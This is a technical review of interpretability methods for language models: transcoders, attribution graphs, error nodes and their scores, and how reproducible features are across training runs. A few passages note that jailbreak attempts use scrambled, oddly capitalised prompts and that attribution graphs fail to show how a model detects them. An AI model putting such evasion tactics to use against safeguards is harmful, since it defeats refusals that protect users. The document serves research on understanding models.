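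The transcoder's normalised error was just 1 per cent. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the closest feature, the average cosine similarity was only 0.709, where 1 would be a perfect match. The transcoder had recovered the model's parts only approximately, even though its outputs were almost perfect and it had the right number of units. The researchers didn't test a CLT, so their result doesn't favour either side in the licence case, but it does show that a PLT graph can't be treated as the correct answer.

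The licence comparison has other weaknesses. Different groups trained the two transcoders, so differences in training, rather than the cross-layer design, may explain the missing feature. Two transcoders of the same kind can also learn different features if their training starts from different random numbers. One reader objected that the example shows only that this CLT missed this feature. The team replied that the loss encourages such omissions and said it was working on more cases.

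The choice of text also matters because this passage appears in millions of software projects. Given that sort of repeated example, Olah's transcoder learned a feature that the network lacked. If the same thing happened here, the CLT's memorised account could come from its own training data, even if writing across layers gave it no advantage. A member of the team has also said that CLTs do poorly on memorised sequences in general, but could not explain why. An ordinary sentence that requires a known intermediate step would be a better test.

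### Whether the difference matters in practice

Another reader questioned whether a shortcut matters if it always gives the right answer. In this reader's view, a wrong mechanism does harm only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and the team should have tested the Boolean CLT on numbers other than 1 and −1.

A handmade version of the lookup table shows what such a test could find. If a is 1.5, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then in the original network e is 1.5 and i is 0.5. The handmade table has four features, each active only when its sum is above 3. The highest sum here is 2.5, so no feature is active and i is 0. The two mechanisms therefore disagree on some inputs, though the trained CLT has different weights and the team didn't report this test for it.

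The team replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but a description of how one works would be false of the other.

For attribution graphs, the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Researchers build and use the graphs to predict the effects of interventions, and an intervention puts the model into an unusual state even when the prompt is ordinary. Erasing e and h from the Boolean network is an example. A shortcut that is harmless for predicting the next word can therefore give the wrong answer when someone suppresses a feature.

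### Proposed fixes

The team behind the Boolean network thought the most promising fix was to change the loss so that it penalizes the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of the length of those vectors joined together. The penalty for writing equally to nine layers would then be nine units instead of three. Anthropic already knew both versions from its work on crosscoders, which are dictionaries that read from and write to several layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues used the separate sum there but noted that the joined length gave a better balance between accuracy and the total number of active features. According to a note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the separate sum also encourages features to be exclusive to one of the models being compared, whereas the proposed fix needs them to be exclusive to one layer.

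Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen3, reported in an online comment that he had tried this change. It made little difference to how the active features were spread over layers. It also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set.

The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the example with nine layers, the separate sum raises the penalty only from tanh(3) to tanh(9), or from 0.995 to 1.000, which is too little to be a deterrent. The change would matter more with a smaller constant. Hansen's trial was also informal, and he looked at the number of active features per layer, not at whether the missing steps had come back. The result counts against the fix as a simple remedy but doesn't refute the account of the incentive.

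Another option is to limit how far a feature can write, for example to the next five layers. In an 80-layer model, this would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. The Boolean shortcut would remain, however, because it spans only two layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues tried similar windows in their crosscoders and found that performance changed steadily with the width of the window, and that no narrow window captured most of the benefit. They measured accuracy and sparsity, not faithfulness, so a narrow window's loss on those measures might be worth accepting. The joint report lists restricted ranges as an open question.

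Training could also discourage large differences in activity between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues forced every layer to use exactly ten features in TopK experiments on Qwen3, the share of variance left unexplained rose only slightly, from 27.1 to 27.6 per cent. But a fixed number might force a layer that does very little to use meaningless features. A CLT could also satisfy the requirement while still skipping the step that matters.

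Olah's proposal aims at the mechanism more directly. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He adds a penalty for the difference between the real layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert^2$$

The full table would take a great deal of compute to calculate, so training compares the two only along random directions. In the absolute-value network, this removed the datapoint feature, but some of the remaining features were still slightly off.

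The Boolean network suggests that the same comparison could detect skipped steps. When the expression is true, i rises by one unit for every unit added to e between the layers. In the CLT, i doesn't change, because no active second-layer feature reads e. Olah tested only a single layer, though, and warns that a transcoder might learn to imitate the right slopes with features that contribute almost nothing to the output. Olah also notes that real models store several concepts in the same neurons, so their Jacobians contain some interference that a good transcoder shouldn't copy.

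Another suggestion is to reward features whose activity follows that of the model's own neurons. Like most of these fixes, it has no published test on a language model, so for now researchers have to look for skipped steps after training.

### Counting steps in a graph

The developers' own comparison shows how much the number of steps depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the average path length from the prompt to the output, giving stronger paths more weight. The average is 2.3 for a CLT with 10 million features and 3.7 for PLTs of the same size. The underlying model is the same, so at least one of these numbers can't be the length of the model's own computation.

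The difference shows in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with Denmark. The PLT graph contains a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT replaces them with features in layer 1. The developers wanted this kind of merging because seven repetitions of "Copenhagen" are not seven steps of reasoning. Merging also makes tracing more reliable, since a single missing feature in a PLT chain can cut off everything before it.

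But in the PLT graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other. CLT graphs don't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the interactions also happen in the model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful. They published this example with the method, a year before the Boolean study.

The Boolean study suggests distinguishing a real step from a repeated concept by checking whether the earlier layer writes in a different direction from the later one. A layer that produces "Denmark" for a later layer to use writes something new, while one that only amplifies "Copenhagen" writes more of the same. The stronger test is to stop the earlier layer's output from reaching the later layer. The answer should change if the later layer was using an intermediate result, and stay the same if it was merely repeating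 the concept.

These biases make some of the Haiku claims more secure than others. If a CLT graph shows a middle step, such as the Texas features in the Dallas graph, that is fairly good evidence that the model takes that step, because the loss would have rewarded leaving it out. The direct route from Dallas to Austin in the same graph is less certain. It may represent a memorised association, or part of it may be the Texas step hidden inside an early feature that writes to later layers.

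Claims that a step is absent are the most vulnerable to this problem. The jailbreak claim is weaker to the extent that it relies on missing CLT features, because Haiku could have represented the whole word "BOMB" in advance without the graph showing it. The same caution applies to Jacopin's failure to find rhyme features at the line break, except in Gemma 2 2B, where patching gave the same result.

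Researchers therefore need to intervene on each step separately in the original model before they can treat the length of a graph's path as the number of steps the model takes. In a chain with two intermediate facts, replacing the first fact should change both the second fact and the answer, while replacing the second should change only the answer. The swaps of Texas for California test one link of this kind.

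## How much of the computation the graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph doesn't show skipped steps, but it does show ordinary inaccuracy, because whatever a transcoder fails to reproduce goes into an error node, where the trace stops. The errors therefore give some idea of how much a graph leaves out, but researchers measure this in several ways. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers use "dark matter" for at least three quantities: the share of internal activity that the features fail to reproduce, the share of a graph's influence that comes through error nodes, and the share of prompts without a satisfying explanation. These quantities can't be converted into one another.

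### Reconstruction error and matching answers

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The largest CLT for the 18-layer test model had an error of 11.5 per cent, with 10 million features and an average of 88 active per token. Ameisen and colleagues averaged both figures over layers. Normalised reconstruction error, as usually defined, is the squared error in the predicted MLP outputs as a share of the outputs' total variation.

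Squaring makes the gap look smaller than it is. If a typical MLP output has length 10, its squared length is 100, and an error of 21.7 per cent means that the missing part has a squared length of 21.7, or a length of about 4.7. The part that Haiku's CLT misses is therefore nearly half as long as the output. For the 18-layer model, the missing part is about a third as long as the output.

The 21.7 per cent figure covers only Haiku's MLPs and doesn't measure how much the missing part matters, so it can't be read as the share of Haiku's computation that is unexplained. Shi and colleagues describe a point in a model where the direction with the most variation had almost no effect on the output after the first token, yet a sparse autoencoder used 593 features to represent it. In Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens, by contrast, a component with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's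 representation had most of the effect. When the researchers exchanged that component for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they exchanged the rest of the representation. The missing part of Haiku's MLP outputs could therefore be nearly irrelevant to an answer, or it could contain the decisive step.

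Comparing final answers tests this more directly. When CLT features replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same in 50 per cent of cases. The test left out easy cases, such as the second half of a common phrase, so the figure for all text would presumably be higher.

The test is strict because one large error in any layer can change the answer, and even a tiny one can when two words are nearly tied. It is also lenient, since the replacement model can reach the same answer as the original model through different steps. The result is weak evidence about any particular graph, because a graph describes the local replacement model, which adds the errors back and so always gives the original answer.

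### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduced two scores for how much of a graph depends on errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies them to conversations and defines both in words. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt entirely through features. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight on those that influence the output more.

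A graph with only two features shows the difference:

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.7 from feature 2, 0.3 from an error node |
| Feature 2 | 0.8 from feature 1, 0.2 from an error node |
| Feature 1 | 1.0 from the prompt |

Only one path leads from the prompt to the output without starting at an error. Its strength is the product of its edges, so the replacement score is

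$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 1.0 = 0.56$$

The other 0.44 starts at error nodes: 0.3 directly and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 by way of feature 2.

For completeness, each node needs a weight. The output counts as 1, since Ameisen and colleagues weight output nodes by their probability and this graph has only one. Feature 2 has an influence of 0.7, and feature 1 has 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The shares of their inputs that don't come from errors are 0.7, 0.8 and 1, which gives

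$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.56 \times 1}{1 + 0.7 + 0.56} = \frac{1.82}{2.26} \approx 0.81$$

The same graph scores 0.56 for replacement and 0.81 for completeness. The gap grows with the number of steps. In a chain of ten nodes that each get 10 per cent of their input from errors, completeness is 0.9, but only about 0.35 of the influence (0.9 to the tenth power) can be traced back to the start. The replacement score is more relevant to how a model got from a prompt to an answer.

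Neither score depends on whether anyone understands the features. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because they had seen it only in ordinary text. That mistake would not have changed either score. The researchers name the gap between a feature's label and what it represents as another major source of error, which the error nodes don't measure.

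### Comparing published scores

| Model and transcoder | Replacement | Completeness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| 18-layer model, per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | 0.72 | – | Lindsey and colleagues, joint report |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Draye and colleagues |

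The scores in the first two rows come from a single example prompt, although Shi and colleagues quote them as general results. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged scores over 260 prompts. In those averages too, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement, and each further increase in the number of features helped less.

Much of the difference between 0.37 and 0.61 may come from the length of the paths. The two graphs have nearly the same completeness, so errors take up a similar share of the input at each step. In another example, the Zagreb analogy, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the influence with the CLT and 78 per cent with per-layer transcoders, paths of those lengths would keep roughly 60 and 40 per cent, close to the published 0.61 and 0.37. Shi and colleagues also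 suggest that influence is less likely to pass through an error on a shorter path. If some of the CLT's paths are short because it skipped steps, part of its higher score comes from that fault.

Draye and colleagues' open transcoders have the highest scores in the table, even though they explain only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in what they reconstruct, less than the 18-layer model's CLT does. The higher scores don't necessarily mean better graphs, because the models and prompts differ. One of Draye and colleagues' examples, 'The opposite of "large" is', scored 0.77, but it is an easy prompt, and the 18-layer evaluation would probably have excluded prompts like it.

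*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* scored graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, and both scores rose with the number of turns. The paper suggests that longer conversations might spread the computation over more features, or that single tokens might have less influence, but leaves the question open. A fair comparison between transcoders therefore needs the same model and the same prompts. The scores from Ameisen and colleagues come from the 18-layer model, so they don't show how complete Haiku's graphs are.

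### What pruning removes

All these scores describe full graphs, which are too large to read. To score a pruned graph, the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues adds the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and token. In the two-feature graph, pruning feature 1 would leave feature 2 with only errors as input. The replacement score would fall from 0.56 to 0, because no path would reach the prompt, and completeness would fall from 0.81 to 0.41.

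Real graphs lose less, since pruning removes the least influential nodes first. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt to four different levels:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, errors and pruned nodes together supply 30 per cent of the weighted input, and a reader still has 55 nodes to interpret.

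Researchers can also get small graphs by training a transcoder with very few active features, but this leaves more of the computation in the error nodes from the start. On GPT-2, contributors to the joint report found that combining sparse training with pruning works best. They recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

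Graphs for long prompts can leave out even more of the computation. In their Qwen3 study, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen traced inputs for only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs strained the computer's memory. They consider the remaining features unlikely to matter.

The diagrams in the Haiku paper are much smaller than any of these graphs, and they have no scores. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output such a diagram accounts for. This is because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem, and leaving them out would lower the score. That is reasonable for a diagram, but it means nobody knows how much of Haiku's behaviour the best-known diagrams explain.

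### Where errors hide the important part

An average score also can't show where in a graph the errors are. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, someone asks Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled letters and odd capitalisation, and Haiku refuses. The graph contains features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so it doesn't show how Haiku detected a harmful request.

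Ameisen and colleagues aren't surprised, because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would probably reconstruct it badly. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because people who try to get around a model's refusals use strange prompts on purpose.

The same obstacle appears in graphs of open models. In the joint report, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen write that error nodes are in many cases "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. They don't say how many cases, and readers can't work out the number from published case studies, because a researcher whose graph ends in error nodes will usually try another prompt.

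### What the errors contain

Research on sparse autoencoders suggests that the errors are too predictable to be random noise, so a graph that leaves them out may be missing something of interest. Shi and colleagues review a study in which Engels and others tried to predict an autoencoder's error from the internal state it had been given, using only a linear formula. On public autoencoders, mostly for Gemma 2, the formula explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in an average coordinate of the error and 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared size.

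Engels and others think the errors combine features the autoencoder hasn't learned, dense structure that a few active features can't capture, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. The predictable part of the errors shrank as autoencoders got wider, as one would expect if it consisted largely of unlearned features. The rest stayed about the same size. Leaving out either part made the model's predictions worse. Shi and colleagues caution that predicting an error is different from interpreting it.

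Wider autoencoders may never remove the whole error. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained share of variance as

$$0.186 + 2.708\, \hat{d}^{\,-0.317}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the number of features. With 16,000 features the formula gives about 31 per cent, and with a million about 22. It never goes below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes that anyone tested, and it need not apply to other methods. Larger autoencoders also had trouble with largely the same passages as smaller ones, so a bigger transcoder might not be much help with a scrambled request.

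The number of missing concepts may be much larger than the missing variance suggests, because a concept that rarely occurs adds little to the average error, even if it is important on a particular prompt. In a test that Shi and colleagues describe, Korznikov and others built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some of them far more frequent than others. Autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. Recovery varied a lot between types of autoencoder, and it may be better or worse in real models.

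An attribution graph also treats each error as a constant. In the real model, the error depends on earlier layers, so it changes when someone suppresses an earlier feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measures the effect of this simplification in graphs built from sparse autoencoders. Predictions that kept the old error were off by an average of 0.269 logits, even when they used the exact new values of all later features. A difference of that size changes a word's odds by about 30 per cent. This may be one reason why the predicted effects of an intervention diverge from the measured ones over several layers.

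All of this evidence comes from autoencoders, which reconstruct a state, not transcoders, which predict an MLP's output. The errors probably have similar causes, but a transcoder can also fail by getting the MLP's computation wrong.

### A closer match and a worse score

An obvious remedy is to train transcoders to preserve the model's answers as well as its MLP outputs. Contributors to the joint report tried this on GPT-2, using per-layer transcoders with a skip connection (an added linear path). They ran the model with all its transcoders in place and no error nodes, and fine-tuned the transcoders to lower the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting word probabilities are from the original ones. They hoped the transcoders would then capture more of what matters for the computation, making the error nodes less important.

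The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, so the substituted model's outputs were much closer to GPT-2's. The unexplained variance hardly changed, going from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the graphs depended slightly more on errors.

The transcoders may have learned to compensate for each other. When they all run together, a later transcoder can correct an earlier one's mistake, which improves the final answer. A graph adds the error back in at every layer, so there is no mistake left to correct, and the correction becomes a new error. The contributors didn't test this explanation. They suggest that they may have given too little weight to reconstruction, or that another way of training on the final output might work better.

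Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. On GPT-2, adding skip connections reduced the error but generally didn't raise the replacement score. The contributors suspect that the linear path also carries errors forward from earlier layers. Draye and colleagues tried training directly on the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy. For now, developers mostly train for accurate reconstruction and hope that the graphs improve too.

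### Attention as a given

Error nodes record only the transcoders' errors in approximating the MLPs. The attention patterns come from the original model, and both scores count a path through attention as explained even if the graph doesn't show why the model attended to those positions. A graph could therefore have a perfect score even if it leaves out the main step of the computation.

Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It doesn't show how the model arrived at 1945 as the right year.

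With further work by hand, the team found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that the answer depends on them. The team guesses that these features mark the correct option and that attention then uses the mark to retrieve its letter. Suppressing the features can show that the mark matters, but the graph has no edge showing what caused the model to attend to that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless", and chose case studies in which attention wasn't central.

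Adding the missing edges is difficult because attention depends on two positions at once. The model compares a query vector from the position that is looking with a key vector from the position it might look at. If each vector is a sum of contributions from features, the attention score is a sum over pairs:

$$\Big(\sum_i q_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j k_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} q_i \cdot k_j$$

With 100 active features at each position, one attention score has 10,000 terms, and there is a separate score for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, as with the five heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, so examining one head at a time can be misleading.

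Hanna and colleagues note in their circuit-tracer paper that a later extension by Kamath and others deals with frozen attention by adding sparse autoencoders for attention or for the residual stream. In August 2025 the joint report said that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. The Neuronpedia graphs for Qwen3-1.7B have since done so for one small model. CLT-Forge still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues list this as its first limitation. Most outside studies that use attribution graphs have the same limitation.

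### Features that stayed off

A graph contains only features that were active, but a model may give an answer because another feature stayed inactive. The Haiku paper's account of hallucination depends on such inactive features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so the graph shows neither them nor the suppression that allowed Haiku to answer.

Anthropic's researchers found the mechanism by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. This works well when researchers already suspect what the model might have done instead. Otherwise, they have tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, but don't report trying it.

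Studying the transcoder's weights over many prompts doesn't avoid the problem. To filter out meaningless connections, researchers keep only those between features that are often active together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection between them even though it matters.

### Spotting wrong reasoning steps

Graphs with so many gaps can still contain useful information. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a study from Meta, tested whether they could reveal mistakes in written reasoning. The team trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, replaced the model's MLPs with them, and drew a graph for every step of its solutions. They reduced each graph to a list of statistics, such as the number of active features, their strength, their spread across layers, and how densely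 they were connected. A classifier then learned to use these statistics to tell wrong steps from right ones.

The first two columns of figures show how often a randomly chosen wrong step looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The last two columns show the share of right steps that a method would flag if it had to catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones.

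| Task | Graphs | Best other method | False alarms, graphs | False alarms, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% | 63% |
| School maths in words (GSM8K) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% | 86% |

The other methods, including two probes, used the model's output probabilities or its internal states. The graphs did better on all three tasks, and by a wide margin on arithmetic. But on word problems, a detector that caught nearly all the mistakes would also flag four-fifths of the correct steps. The team also says the method takes too much computing power to be a practical checker.

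The classifier learned mostly task-specific patterns. It scored 57.0 per cent when trained on arithmetic and tested on word problems, below the best method that didn't use graphs. When trained on word problems and tested on logic, it scored 45.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic as one trained only on arithmetic, and slightly better on word problems than one trained only on those, but it scored only 65.2 per cent on logic. These graphs seem to contain no general sign of bad reasoning.

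The arrows between features also contributed less than one might expect. When the team left out all the statistics on how the arithmetic graphs were connected, the score fell only from 92.5 to 90.9 per cent. Leaving out the statistics on the features' activity and influence lowered it to 88.3 per cent. A list of active features without a graph might therefore have done fairly well, although the influence scores depend on the arrows.

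These graphs also have no error nodes, unlike Anthropic's. The team analysed the model that runs on transcoders, so there was no remainder to add back. The results show that transcoder features carry information about mistakes, but they don't measure how much is lost in the error nodes of an ordinary graph.

When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Meta's modified model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the team set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In Haiku, setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output. Meta's model had no hidden part of the MLPs left to preserve the original answer, which may explain why the intervention worked so easily. The team reports only one other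 correction of this kind, made by strengthening a feature that was too weak, and calls the experiment a proof of concept.

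## One model described by different sets of features

Replacement and completeness scores measure how much of a model's computation a transcoder captures, but not whether a second transcoder trained on the same model would capture it with the same features. If it wouldn't, the nodes of an attribution graph depend partly on how the transcoder happened to be trained. The two accounts of how Gemma completes the MIT licence text suggest this might happen, but they came from transcoders of different designs. A cleaner comparison changes only the seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from.

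### The same training with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this comparison by training two sparse autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, a small research model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

Features have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder vectors, the patterns that features detect, and once on the decoder vectors, the patterns that features write. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on an MLP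 in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose kept that figure in the 2026 conference version.

Across nine autoencoders trained with different random seeds, about 35 per cent of an average autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in another run responded to stray characters inside longer words. A clear meaning therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. The overlap also shrank as the number of features grew, which is a problem because researchers usually use larger sets of features to explain more of a model.

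In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similar decoder vector. The average feature reappeared in about three-quarters of those runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and roughly a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. The average is much higher than 42 per cent, but this test ignored the encoder vectors and used a different model, layer and number of features.

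The features that reappear also have more effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an autoencoder's reconstruction and ran GPT-2 on what was left. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Even so, removing the unstable features changed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Automatic explanations mentioned a substring for 39 per cent of the unstable features and 11 per cent of the stable ones. They mentioned a phrase for 4 per cent of the unstable features and 32 per cent of the stable ones.

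With longer training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. Across models, it ranged from under 5 per cent in every Gemma-2-2B setting tested to 47 per cent in one Pythia-160M setting.

### Why a feature can vanish and its meaning remain

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that fail to reappear in other runs, lie in much the same region of the model's internal space from run to run, and that this region has fewer dimensions than the one the stable features span. The runs seem to divide a common region in different ways, so a feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise.

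Gerasimov and colleagues showed how features could become unstable across runs, using artificial data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were spread through the whole space, and the other twenty lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the eighty in nearly every run. Features for the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed fairly well on where the plane was. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so an autoencoder has many ways to describe the plane almost equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism can produce instability but may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

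The circles on which Llama represents numbers lie in planes of this kind. If a transcoder tiles such a circle with features, those features could fall in different places from one run to the next. Two graphs of the same addition might contain different "6 + 9" features even if Llama's computation was the same.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on five million tokens came close to the larger run's reconstruction quality, but only 2 per cent of the features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

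### Transcoder features that copy neurons

These three studies concern autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs require transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that correspond to something fixed in the model. Their candidate was the model's raw neurons, because Arora and colleagues had already traced Llama's answers through its neurons. If those neurons are interpretable enough, transcoders may partly be relearning them.

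To compare a feature with a neuron, one needs to know what pattern the neuron detects. In Gemma, Qwen and Llama, a neuron multiplies two signals:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up}\cdot x$$

$x$ is the MLP's input, and $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A strongly active neuron therefore usually has a positive $g$, and its activation is close to $g \times u$. The activation is about 9 if both signals are 3, and about −9 if $g$ is 3 and $u$ is −3. A positive activation requires an input that resembles the sum of the two patterns, $w_{up} + w_{gate}$, while a negative one depends on their difference, $w_{up} - w_{gate}$, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat every neuron as two features, one for each sign.

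They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the 13 public transcoders they examined, these features form a distinct cluster.

| Model | Share of all features | Share of active features | Share of graph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 53% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 55% | 72% |
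| Qwen3 8B | 8% | 52% | 46% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 35% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7% | 25% | 38% |

The first two columns cover the second half of each model's layers, with a threshold of 0.7. The last column covers the final third of the layers in graphs pruned to 25 features per token, with a threshold of 0.6, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Neuron features are a small part of most transcoders but a large part of the active features, because on average they activate more than ten times as often as other features.

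The paper's headline figure of over 50 per cent of late-layer activations holds for most of the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 transcoders but not for the Llama ones. Neuron features are also much rarer in the first third of the layers, where they never made up more than a third of the graph nodes and stricter pruning usually lowered their share.

### Testing the features that aren't neurons

A feature that matches no single neuron could still be right, since it might represent a combination of several. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. Jacobians are the tables of slopes that Olah proposed to match during training. Each active feature contributes one part of the transcoder's Jacobian, so the parts can be added up separately for different groups of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's full Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about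 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for the remaining features.

This suggests that most of the other features improve the reconstruction without responding to small changes as the MLP does. That would be a drawback in a graph meant to predict the effects of interventions. But slopes describe only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't compare the two groups under the large interventions that researchers use. Even the whole transcoder's 0.3 is low. In late layers, the model's most active neurons matched its slopes better than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2.

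Next, they trained pairs of TopK transcoders for the same layer, using a different seed for each transcoder in a pair. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Thirty times as many features produced little more than twice as many reproducible ones. For comparison, the layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if each counts twice.

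Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how far features had moved from their random starting vectors. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of neuron features ended up unrelated to where they began. The encoders of the other features kept a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting vectors, so much of what those features detect was set before training began. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, training reached the same loss sooner, and the share of features with an encoder close to a neuron direction rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Two transcoders can therefore be equally accurate and still describe the same layer with quite different features.

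The results on seeds and starting points are much less damaging for JumpReLU transcoders, which include the public Gemma 3 and Qwen3 sets. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku used the same activation function. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, 67,000 recurred with another seed, but only 13,000 were neuron features. At least 54,000 features therefore recurred for some reason other than matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave that reason to future work. Most of the features still in use had also moved far from their starting points, whether or not they matched a neuron. Only the Jacobian test, which they ran on JumpReLU transcoders, counts against the non-neuron features in the sets that most outside studies use.

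Cross-layer transcoders had only a preliminary check. In the public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This pattern is expected if features that write far ahead tend to replace steps the model takes, but it might also appear if a feature correctly merges many repetitions of one concept.

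### Matching the answer without matching the activations

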